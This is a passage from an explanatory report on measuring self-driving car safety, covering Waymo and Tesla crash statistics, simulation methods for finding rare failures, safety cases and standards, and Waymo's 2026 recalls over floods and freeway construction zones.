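Some of the samples were too small to be useful. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag puts the distance at only about 555,000 miles, so the rate is based on two crashes. For crashes with cyclists, the estimate was 1.19 times the human rate, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figures suggest a large reduction, though they count only crashes with an injury.

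No Waymo car had a fatal crash in those 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. That rate is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out motorways. Average human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. Over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has now driven, they would have been in about six fatal crashes, so a lower rate for Waymo would be statistically significant only if its cars had been in one or none.

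About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Only property was damaged in 25 of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo, compared with 18 of the 33 with passengers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

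Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, old cars and all kinds of journeys. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo says it measures the effect on current driving, and that no public data cover both crashes and mileage for taxis or human ride-hailing.

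Waymo does have evidence that accounts for the age of the cars. In a 25-million-mile study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re, its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Because Waymo took part, the study isn't an independent check, and it doesn't address Zipper's point about equivalent trips.

Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles then, the human crash rate used as the benchmark is too low and the true reduction is larger.

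Nobody can run the same comparison for most other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that they are required to report crashes but not miles driven.

### Using evidence from other cities

Waymo's cars in Atlanta had driven 8.6 million miles by June 2026 without a serious-injury crash. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, but the human rate there is 0.22, so Atlanta's miles alone don't show that the cars are safer than human drivers. It seems wasteful to ignore Waymo's other 262.7 million miles, in which similar cars had three such crashes.

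Bayesian statistics offers a way to include them. It begins with a prior, a distribution that says how plausible each possible rate λ is before the new evidence arrives. A convenient choice for crash rates is the gamma distribution:

prior density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)

After k crashes in n miles, the updated distribution has the same form, but a becomes a + k and b becomes b + n. The prior therefore works like a record of earlier driving. With a = 1 and b = 0, all crash rates start out equally plausible, and a record with no crashes gives the rule of three again.

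To bring in the other cities, give their record a weight w between 0 and 1. With distances in millions of miles, the updated distribution for Atlanta has

a = 1 + 3w and b = 8.6 + 262.7w

| Weight given to the other cities | 95 per cent upper bound for Atlanta, per million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.03 |

Even a weight of 0.03 brings the bound below the human rate. The case for Atlanta is therefore strong unless driving there has almost nothing in common with driving in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

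The formula does not determine w, however, so someone has to judge how similar the cities are, and the similarity may differ from one danger to another. The record from Los Angeles provides a good deal of evidence about rear-end collisions in Atlanta but none about driving in snow, and none of Waymo's current cities gets much snow. Developers could count simulated miles as prior evidence in the same way, but they would then have to judge how far to trust the simulator.

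### Old software, new places

Software changes also make it harder to decide how much weight to give past miles. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, but a passenger rides with only the latest. Waymo says that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total, and that splitting the miles by version would make the results less certain. Safety researchers have long pooled data from different versions of a technology, even from different manufacturers, for the same reason.

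Subtracting one of Waymo's cumulative updates from the next gives a rough check on whether its safety record has worsened recently. Its figures to the end of March 2026 also imply three serious-injury crashes, so the following 50 million miles or so apparently added none, when human drivers would have had about eight. The rule of three puts the rate in that quarter below 0.06 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.21. Unless missing police reports change the count, there was no serious decline in safety that quarter.

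There is less time to test a single release. At 4 million miles a week, it takes about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that a new release has a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. Showing that it causes no more deaths than human drivers takes over a year, and the developer may have replaced it by then.

A faulty update could also go unnoticed in the pooled crash rate. Suppose an update raises the rate of serious crashes tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per million miles. The fleet would then average 1.6 serious crashes in four weeks, with a 20 per cent chance of none. Adding 1.6 crashes to Waymo's record would raise the pooled rate only from 0.011 to 0.016 per million miles.

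Tesla's record is more recent but short. Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* appeared in early September 2026, so about two-thirds of the 3.11 million miles came in roughly the last six weeks of the period. Only 113,000 of the miles were in rain. With no injuries in that distance, the upper bound on the injury rate in rain is one per 38,000 miles, which is far too loose to show that the cars are safe in wet weather.

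Averages also depend on the roads a fleet uses. In the IIHS sample, 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Analysts have objected that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). When the company adds motorways or a new city, the old average no longer matches its mix of driving, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over.

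### Repeated failure in one situation

A fleet can have an excellent injury record and still repeatedly mishandle the same situation. For example, a hypothetical fleet that drives 100 million miles and meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles would meet 10,000 of them. If it illegally passes 5 per cent, it commits 500 violations. If one violation in 2,000 injures a child, the expected number of injuries is 0.25. At Waymo's overall rate, the fleet would have about 67 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 377 for human drivers. Adding the expected school bus injuries raises the fleet's total to 67.25, which is still 82 per cent below the human figure.

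A hundred different weaknesses of this size would add 25 injury crashes, raising the total by more than a third. The total still wouldn't show which weaknesses were responsible, because each would have caused a quarter of a crash on average. Showing that a particular weakness causes an injury crash no more than once per 400 million miles would take 1.2 billion miles without an injury crash from that weakness.

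According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools. None of the reported incidents involved a collision or an injury, so they would not add to Tesla's injury count even if the reports are true.

Counting violations per encounter exposes such a weakness much sooner than counting injuries per mile. If a car passes 5 per cent of stopped school buses, a sample of 60 independent encounters has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one violation. If a fleet meets one such bus every 10,000 miles, it needs to drive about 600,000 miles to meet 60, which is less than a fifth of the distance Tesla's fleet had driven by mid-October. But this method works only if someone thinks to check how the car behaves around school buses, and if the car's logs record that a bus was there.

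## Searching for rare failures in simulation

A fleet may have to drive 600,000 miles to meet 60 stopped school buses, but a simulator can stage 60 such encounters in minutes without putting anyone at risk. Developers can use simulated encounters to find failures or to estimate how often failures will happen on the road. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) treats these as separate tasks. A search can stop at the first failure, however unusual the conditions, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure and account for how often its conditions arise in ordinary driving. If an engineer makes a simulated child run out at the worst possible moment 1,000 times and the car hits her 300 times, the engineer has found a failure to fix but still doesn't know how often such collisions would happen on the road.

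### The cost of plain sampling

The most direct way to estimate the rate is to run the software n times in randomly chosen conditions, each as common as it is on the road, and divide the number of failures by n. If the true failure probability is P, the standard error as a fraction of P is

√[(1 − P)/(nP)] ≈ 1/√(nP)

Estimating the failure rate with an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs. At 30 seconds a run, this is 95 years of simulated driving, and the developer would have to repeat it for every new version of the software.

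### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test, then corrects for this in the calculation. Engineers draw the conditions x from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, instead of from their natural distribution p. The estimate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

where c is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. If the test makes a condition 1,000 times as common as it is on the road, each failure in that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure.

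In an ideal case, the test makes every kind of failure 100,000 times more common, so the overall rate rises from one in a million runs to one in ten. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001. About 90 of 900 runs will fail, which gives an estimated failure rate of 90 × 0.00001/900, or one in a million. The relative error is √[0.9/(900 × 0.1)] = 10 per cent, the same as for 100 million plain runs. But to choose q this well, engineers would already have to know which conditions make the car fail.

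The same conditions may also cause a failure only some of the time. Uesato and colleagues show that the best q is then proportional to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure in conditions x. If the car fails in 1 in 100 foggy runs and 1 in 10,000 rainy ones, the test should multiply the share of foggy runs by a factor ten times as large as the factor for rainy runs, even though failure is a hundred times more likely in fog.

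### A precise number that is wrong

The estimate is right on average only if q gives some probability to every condition in which the car can fail. Suppose that in 10 million runs, cars that cut in cause 4 failures and children who step out from behind a bus cause 6, so the true rate is one in a million. An engineer designs a test that raises cut-in failures to 10 per cent of runs but includes no children. In 900 runs, the test produces about 90 failures and an estimate of 0.4 per million, with a standard error of 10 per cent of the estimate. The true rate is 2.5 times as high, but the engineer can't tell this from the results.

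Adding a few children to the test runs hardly helps. If failures involving children occur in one test run in 10 million, each such failure has a weight of 6. The chance that 900 runs contain one is about 1 in 11,000, and if they do, the estimate jumps to about 6,700 times the true rate. The average over a huge number of these 900-run tests would be correct, but almost every one would give an estimate that is too low.

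Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain random tests alongside the weighted ones, and using the plain estimate if the plain tests find several failures. The combined procedure then never needs more than twice as many runs as plain sampling. In this example, though, plain sampling would need about 1.7 million runs on average to find one failure involving a child.

### Searching for the most likely failure

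Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way to make a car fail. The driving software stays fixed, and a reinforcement-learning agent controls its surroundings, such as a pedestrian's steps or the noise in the sensor readings. The agent gets a large penalty if a run ends without a failure. Otherwise its total reward is

Σ ln p(a_t | s_t)

where p(a_t | s_t) is the natural probability of the agent's action a_t in the situation s_t. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these terms, so its logarithm is a sum that the agent can build up step by step. If a pedestrian who sprints blindly into the road has a probability of one in a billion, the reward is −20.7. If one who hesitates and then steps out has a probability of one in a million, it is −13.8, so the agent learns to prefer the second.

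The failure sequence the search finds is an example to fix. Its probability can be far lower than the overall failure rate. If a thousand other failure sequences were almost as likely, the overall rate would be nearly a thousand times higher.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran a crash search similar to the adaptive stress testing for self-driving cars in a 2018 paper by Koren and colleagues. Their agent controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car on a three-lane motorway. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, which gave more than a trillion combinations at each step. The agent earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. In one crash it found, three vehicles surrounded the tested car and left it nowhere to go. Without a term for probability in the reward, such a search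 can return crashes that would hardly ever happen or that no driver could avoid.

A search that records only whether the car crashed also has little information to guide it before the first crash. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) instead uses a continuous safety measure, the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimates how often it falls below a threshold. A near miss then counts as closer to failure than an uneventful drive. But like other collision-based scores, this measure doesn't guide a search toward cars that drive smoothly past a school bus's stop arm.

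### Learning from weaker versions

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict when an agent would fail, using records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. The network estimates the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To find a failure in the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

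The driving experiment used TORCS, a racing simulator, with a new track shape for each run. Hitting a wall counted as a failure. The experiment included five trained agents. For the median agent, finding a failure took an average of 1,000 runs with random testing and 5 with the predictor. Random testing took 2.7 hours, compared with about 6 minutes using the predictor, including 5 minutes to train it.

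The predictor also reduced the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate. Importance sampling needed 750 runs to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95 per cent of the time, while plain sampling needed 11,000. The gain was smaller than for the search because an estimate has to include failures to which the predictor gives a low probability.

This approach depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. If early versions of a car hit parked vehicles, but the final version ignores school bus stop arms because of a late change to the training data, the predictor will direct the search toward parked vehicles rather than school buses.

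### Dense reinforcement learning

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) describe how the rarity of dangerous events makes self-driving cars hard to train and test. When a scene has many variables, almost all the data contain very little information about these events, and every improvement in safety makes the useful data scarcer. They show that if critical events make up one sample in a million, training on all the data can make the variance of each update a million times larger than training on the critical samples alone. The proof assumes, among other things, that the non-critical samples contribute only noise.

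Long drives are difficult for importance sampling too, because a run's weight is the product of its weights at each step. Suppose the test alters the traffic at all 300 steps of a 30-second run, and each step's weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05. The average squared weight of a run is then 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million, and the number of runs needed can grow in proportion. If the test alters only five steps, the average squared weight is 1.28.

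Feng and colleagues therefore had the simulated traffic behave like recorded human drivers except at selected moments, when a neural network set the probability that the most threatening vehicle would make a dangerous manoeuvre. To train the network, they discarded every time step without an immediate risk of a crash, which in most settings removed over 99.7 per cent of the steps. The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence.

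| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

In the first setting, the crash rate rose from about one in 6 million tests to one in 310. If the weights had been equal, about 9,300 tests would have been enough. Because the weights varied, it took ten times as many, which was still about 2,100 times fewer than with ordinary traffic.

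To check the result, the team ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and 3.15 million in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two sets of results agreed on the overall crash rate, the types of crash, their severity and the pattern of near misses. Another version of the training underestimated the true crash rate, even though it caused more and more crashes as it went on. It had trained on data from the same distribution that it was adjusting, which broke the link between its reward and the accuracy of the estimate.

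### Attackers that adapt, and scenes from dashcams

More recent work uses similar attacks to improve the driving policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, which alternates between training an attacking vehicle and training the driving policy. The attacker's model proposes several paths, and a formula estimates how much reward the driving policy would earn against each. Training then makes the paths with lower estimated rewards more likely, using the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss and a penalty for departing from normal traffic. The preferences come entirely from the formula, which picked the same path as a full simulation in 80 per cent of comparisons.

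Across six learning methods and five kinds of simulated traffic, drivers trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24.0 per cent of tests, compared with 32.0 per cent for drivers trained only on replayed traffic and 27.9 per cent for those trained with CAT, an earlier form of adversarial training. ADV-0 also reduced near misses in difficult scenes from real driving logs. But drivers trained with ADV-0 still crashed in 15.9 per cent of tests with ordinary replayed traffic, so the results don't show whether the method could find the one-in-a-million failures that remain in a good driver.

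The paper argues that other methods overfit to their own attacks, but its average crash rates give little support for this. Drivers trained against attacks from hand-written rules crashed slightly more often in tests with those same attacks than drivers trained with CAT did (27.9 per cent compared with 26.1 per cent).

Dashcam videos are another source of rare scenes, ones that really happened. Ghosh and colleagues matched videos of road works in 17 American cities to Google Street View images to recover each car's position and the true scale of the scene. To check the 4,244 reconstructions, they replayed the human driver's path in the simulator and kept the 2,201 scenes in which it scored over 90 out of 100. The drivers had all got through without causing an incident, so a low score probably meant an error in the reconstruction, but it could also mean that the scene was unusual. Recorded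 human driving scores only 85 on a standard set of difficult scenes from a professional fleet, so a cutoff of 90 may remove some of the rare situations that the benchmark is meant to contain.

### Human judgement in the simulated traffic

The weights in importance sampling are correct only if the simulator's ordinary traffic is realistic. If children step out from behind buses ten times as often on real streets as in the simulator, the estimated rate of failures in that situation will be ten times too low, however many simulations the developer runs. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that recordings of traffic often contain only typical behaviour. They built a model based on bounded rationality, the idea that people make reasonable choices with limited time and information, and used it to estimate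 the probability of rare events and generate new situations.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation*, Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues (2023) used a traffic model to generate five versions of what might happen next in each of 500 recorded scenes. People with driving experience watched videos of the versions and chose the most realistic one, or said that none was realistic, in which case the recorded traffic counted as the winner. The team fitted a reward model to these choices in the same way as for comparisons of driving, then used it to fine-tune the traffic model.

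The team tested the traffic model with different goals. The table shows the share of simulated vehicles that crashed or left the road, and how much their acceleration and smoothness differed from those of real traffic (lower is better).

| Goal given to the traffic model | Crashed or left the road | Distance from real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 27.1% → 5.4% | 0.569 → 0.376 |
| Stay on the road | 45.5% → 21.4% | 0.501 → 0.392 |
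| Keep to a target speed | 17.9% → 15.6% | 0.855 → 0.732 |
| Obey a speed limit | 16.5% → 15.2% | 0.359 → 0.361 |
| Reach a set point | 38.7% → 34.1% | 0.564 → 0.734 |

Human feedback reduced failures in every case, but made the vehicles' movements less realistic when they had to reach a set point. Cao and colleagues suggest that the goal may have outweighed the reward model. The same reward model also improved two other traffic models, so developers may be able to reuse a small set of judgements.

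Even the best result, 5.4 per cent of vehicles failing within ten seconds, is far worse than real traffic. Removing most of those crashes is an improvement, but a test for rare failures still needs simulated drivers to make serious mistakes as often as real drivers do. People can pick which of five scenes looks most like real driving, but they can't judge whether a mistake happens once in a million miles or once in ten million.

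Human judgement shapes both the self-driving car and the simulated traffic used to test it, so the same misjudgement can affect both. If raters think it unrealistic for a driver to overtake a car that is waiting for a school bus, the traffic model will produce few drivers who do this, and the developer won't learn how the self-driving car responds to them.

### What the simulator leaves out

Ghosh and colleagues' simulator gives the planner the positions of all objects, and ADV-0 has not yet been extended to camera images, so tests like these can't reveal that a car overlooks a stop arm seen edge-on. Simulators that generate camera images can test perception too, but they introduce new errors. Zeng and Dong report that these include drift over long runs and hallucinated content, and they warn that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving. If a generated stop arm fades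 after a few seconds, even a good car may drive on, and the developer will try to fix a fault the car doesn't have. If the simulator always draws the arm clearly, the developer won't find out whether the car misses arms that are hard to see.

The behaviour of other road users can change the result just as much. In Ghosh and colleagues' test, one planner collided in 51.8 per cent of scenes when the other traffic replayed its recorded movements, and in 39.1 per cent when the traffic reacted. Liu and Feng warn that inaccurate simulation can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

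A search can't find a situation that the simulator can't represent. In Feng and colleagues' motorway tests, the other vehicles could brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. They needed 50 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour, whereas a real car in an emergency might need 25. A following distance that is safe in every simulated run may therefore be too short on the road. Importance sampling can't correct this, because harder braking has a probability of zero in both p and q. The simulation also mainly modelled vehicles and road layout, and counted only physical contact as a crash, so it couldn't test the school-bus rule.

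### When a failure becomes training data

When a search finds a failure, the obvious next step is to train the car on it. The car will probably pass the same scene afterwards, but that is weak evidence that it can handle similar ones. Uesato and colleagues retested agents on every starting condition that had caused a failure in training. The retest found no failures for one agent, a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, although it still fell in random tests.

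Retraining can also make an incomplete test more misleading, just as training against a critic leaves the errors that the critic misses. In the example with cut-ins and children, if retraining removed 99 per cent of the cut-in failures and none of the others, the test's estimate would fall a hundredfold, but the true rate would fall only from 1 per million to about 0.6.

Developers can keep some failures out of training and use them only for testing. They have to assign whole situations to either training or testing, because two runs with the same bus at slightly different speeds are nearly the same test. Test scenes also lose some of their value when developers use them repeatedly to choose between versions. If 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 10 per cent, the one that scores best on 200 test scenes will, by luck, fail only about 6 per cent of them. A fresh set of scenes would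 give a fairer estimate of the chosen version's failure rate. Searching with a different method might also find failures that the first search missed.

### Agreement with real roads

There is little direct evidence that simulated failure rates match real ones. Feng and colleagues' large validation compared one simulation with another. They argue that their ordinary simulated traffic represents the real world because they built it from recorded driving, but they didn't compare the predicted crash rate with the car's record on public roads. Their track tests used a real car in virtual traffic. The figures of 21 and 25 million ordinary tests must have been calculated, since nobody could drive that many on a track.

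Ghosh and colleagues compared their reconstructions with measurements. On a small public dataset, the typical error in the car's recovered path was within 10 centimetres, although a whole scene could be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the map. These results are evidence that the geometry of the scenes is accurate, but not that the failure rates of cars tested in them are.

ADV-0 has a mathematical lower bound on how well the driver will do on real roads. The bound assumes that real traffic stays close to the simulator's traffic model, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the attacker departs from that model. If training discounts future rewards by 1 per cent per step, a common choice, the penalty is about 140√D times the highest possible total reward. Here D measures the attacker's departure in the same way as the penalty that kept self-play close to human driving. D would have to be below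 about 0.00005 for the bound to guarantee even a positive reward, so the attacker could do almost nothing unusual.

A developer with a fleet could test the simulator by predicting how often the cars will brake hard or come close to another vehicle in the next month, and then counting. These events are common enough for a precise check, but crashes are not. If the simulator predicts one crash per million miles and the fleet has ten in 10 million miles, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the prediction. For a failure expected once in 100 million miles, an equally precise check would take a billion miles. Good predictions of hard braking make the simulator more credible, but they don't test its estimate of how often a child steps out from behind a bus.

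## Deciding to release and update the software

Simulated failure rates, road miles and proofs each cover part of what a new version will do, and someone has to decide whether together they justify letting it carry passengers. Developers explain their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), the top-level claim is that the vehicle can drive in its operational design domain without posing an unreasonable risk. Narrower claims support it, and each needs its own evidence.

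### One branch of a safety case

An invented branch about road works on freeways might look like this:

- Claim: the car enters at most one in 2,000 of the closed freeway lanes it meets.
- Argument: perception detects the cones and closure signs, the planner treats any lane behind them as closed, and the simulated closures resemble real ones.
- Evidence: the new version drove through simulations of 6,000 recorded closures and entered none of them.

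With no failures in 6,000 recordings, the rule of three puts the true failure rate at no more than 3/6,000 in conditions like those recorded. But suppose a reviewer notices that the open lane was clear in every recording. On a real freeway, a lorry in that lane may brake hard. If the planner ranks avoiding the lorry above staying out of the closed lane, the car will swerve between two cones and in among the road workers.

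The evidence doesn't cover closures with a hazard in the open lane, so it doesn't support the claim, and another 6,000 recordings of the same kind wouldn't change that. The developer could test such closures, or keep the car away from freeway road works and narrow the claim.

### What the standards ask

UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case. Its principal author was Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. The standard lists what the case has to address, including how the developer trained and checked any learned component, but sets no pass mark or test mileage. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators that would show after release that a claim was wrong. Here, one indicator would be the number of closed lanes the fleet enters each month.

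ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and a correctly installed network miss a school bus's stop arm. Developers have to reduce the risk in known scenarios, gain enough confidence about unknown ones, and set a criterion for how much risk to accept. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists the justifications that the standard allows for this criterion. One is a positive risk balance, meaning that the system prevents more harm than it causes. Another is that reducing the risk further wouldn't be feasible.

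The developer then turns the criterion into a test target. Suppose it accepts one serious injury from entering closed lanes per 100 million freeway miles, its cars meet a closure every 1,000 miles, and one wrongful entry in 50 seriously injures someone. Over 100 million miles, the cars meet 100,000 closures and can wrongly enter at most 50 of them, which is the one in 2,000 in the claim. The developer can use driving logs to measure how often its cars meet closures. But the number of injuries to accept is a value judgement, and the share of wrongful entries that seriously injure someone is a guess while such entries are rare.

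ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI components. It says developers should derive requirements for a learned component from those for the whole vehicle, specify and check datasets as carefully as other engineered parts, and argue that the remaining errors are tolerable. A dataset specification for closures might list cones at night, cones in rain and fallen cones. The specification would reveal the gap in the 6,000 recordings only if someone had thought to include a hazard in the next lane.

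### Waymo's release criteria

In 2025 Waymo announced twelve criteria that it applies before safety-relevant software updates, expansions into new areas and new vehicle platforms. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the criteria help establish that the software meets its stated requirements, performs well for the intended use and place, mitigates known risks, and has monitoring to catch new ones. Reviewers combine measurements with qualitative evidence, and a steering committee and a safety board help ensure that the remaining risk stays in line with targets set in advance.

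People therefore make several of the most important decisions. They choose the targets, judge whether evidence from one city applies to another, and decide what to do when the evidence conflicts, such as when a new version has a lower predicted crash rate but drives worse near road works. The announcement gives no numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether a particular version should have passed.

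The criteria are also applied before anyone knows how the version will perform on the road. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) notes that Waymo treats its acceptance criteria as predictions until deployment. Under the method described in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo then monitors the cars to see whether they meet the metrics it used to approve the version.

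### Why an update can break what worked

A network uses the same weights in many situations, so training it on one can change what it does in another. A toy model with two weights shows how. It brakes when

y = w₁ × (flashing lights) + w₂ × (cones across the lane)

is greater than 1. At first w₁ is 0.8 and w₂ is 0.6. At a closed lane the lights measure 1 and the cones 0.5, so y is 1.1 and the car brakes. It also brakes needlessly for a breakdown truck on the hard shoulder, whose bright lights measure 1.3 and give y = 1.04.

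Engineers retrain the model on the truck example, which has no cones, so training changes only w₁, say to 0.65. The truck now scores 0.85 and the car passes it smoothly. But the closed lane now scores 0.95 and the car drives into it, even though the data on closures hasn't changed. Real networks have millions of weights and more ways to preserve old behaviour, but fixing one behaviour can still break another, as happened at complex intersections in Liu and colleagues' tests.

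After an update, the requirements, the recorded scenes with their labels, the human crash statistics and the brake measurements are still valid. A proof about an unchanged runtime check also holds, but only if the new perception network satisfies the proof's assumptions, which developers have to test again. Results that depend on the network's behavior, such as the 6,000 clean runs, apply only to the old version. Developers can rerun simulations overnight, but repeating road miles takes longer.

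A regression test runs the old and new versions of the software on the same scenes. Suppose the old version fails 40 of 10,000 scenes, and the new one fixes 25 of those but fails 15 that the old one passed. The total falls to 30, but developers still need to examine the 15 new failures separately. If the car enters a closed lane in some of them, developers may want to block the release whatever the total. The test can also miss a failure if it includes too few relevant scenes. If the new version enters one closed lane in 500 and the test set contains 200 closed lanes, there is a 67 per cent chance that it enters none of them.

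Staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, so a new version installed on 5 per cent of them drives 200,000 miles in its first week. If it has a fault that shows up once every 100,000 miles, the developer can expect two incidents that week, instead of the 40 expected if every car had the new version, and has an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For a fault that shows up once every 10 million miles, that chance is 2 per cent, and the whole fleet will probably have the new version before anyone notices.

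When an update fixes a safety fault, releasing it in stages leaves the fault in the cars that are still waiting. A Waymo release that addressed collisions with gates and chains took from 7 November to 26 December 2024 to reach the whole fleet, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). A year later, the fix for cars passing stopped school buses took twelve days. During a rollout, a developer can keep cars without the fix out of situations where the fault matters.

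### Floods: restricting the domain by weather

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo says in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The error was in the decision to continue, since the car had detected the water. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) links the recall to an empty car that ended up in a creek in San Antonio.

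The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was raised. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, software that would make a car respond properly to floodwater did not yet exist. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

Two weeks later, a storm dropped more than two inches of rain on Atlanta during the afternoon rush. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, an empty Waymo got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. Rachael Knudsen, a passenger in another car, told her employer, the *Journal-Constitution*, that her Waymo got stuck three times. It drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and under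 a bridge it took the lane with deeper water while cars in the other lane got through. She said a customer service agent had to reverse it out twice.

Waymo paused service in several cities for about a week. It did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked what a car would do if a burst water main flooded the road (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). A weather control would presumably give no warning of a burst main. Cars still on the road can also get into trouble in a storm that was forecast. On 18 November, two Waymos did so on flooded streets in San Francisco, although the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026).

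### Closed freeway lanes: a restriction lifted too soon

Road works should be easier to exclude, because many closures are planned. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as failing to recognize the zone, wrongly prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards, or both. The invented safety case failed because of doubt about the second possibility.

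Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, still describes the remedy as under development, but according to the amended report, Waymo had started installing it on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

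Even so, eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on Waymo's later filings. Cones, patrol vehicles or works vehicles marked these closures. Waymo tightened the approved domain on 6 November, but three more cars entered a construction zone on 9 November. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury.

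California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service in other states too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its fixes work, and that freeway testing will continue with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

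Keeping driverless cars off freeways altogether is much safer than only keeping them away from known closures, because a car can always detect whether it is on a freeway. A list of planned roadworks doesn't include a lane that a patrol car has just blocked. But the broader restriction also prevents the driverless freeway driving that would test whether the new software works, so the evidence for lifting it has to come from simulation, closed tracks and supervised driving.

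Waymo filed another recall the same day, over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. In May a car had correctly stopped for an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The car needed a rule like the one for school buses, to stay stopped until someone signals that it may go. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

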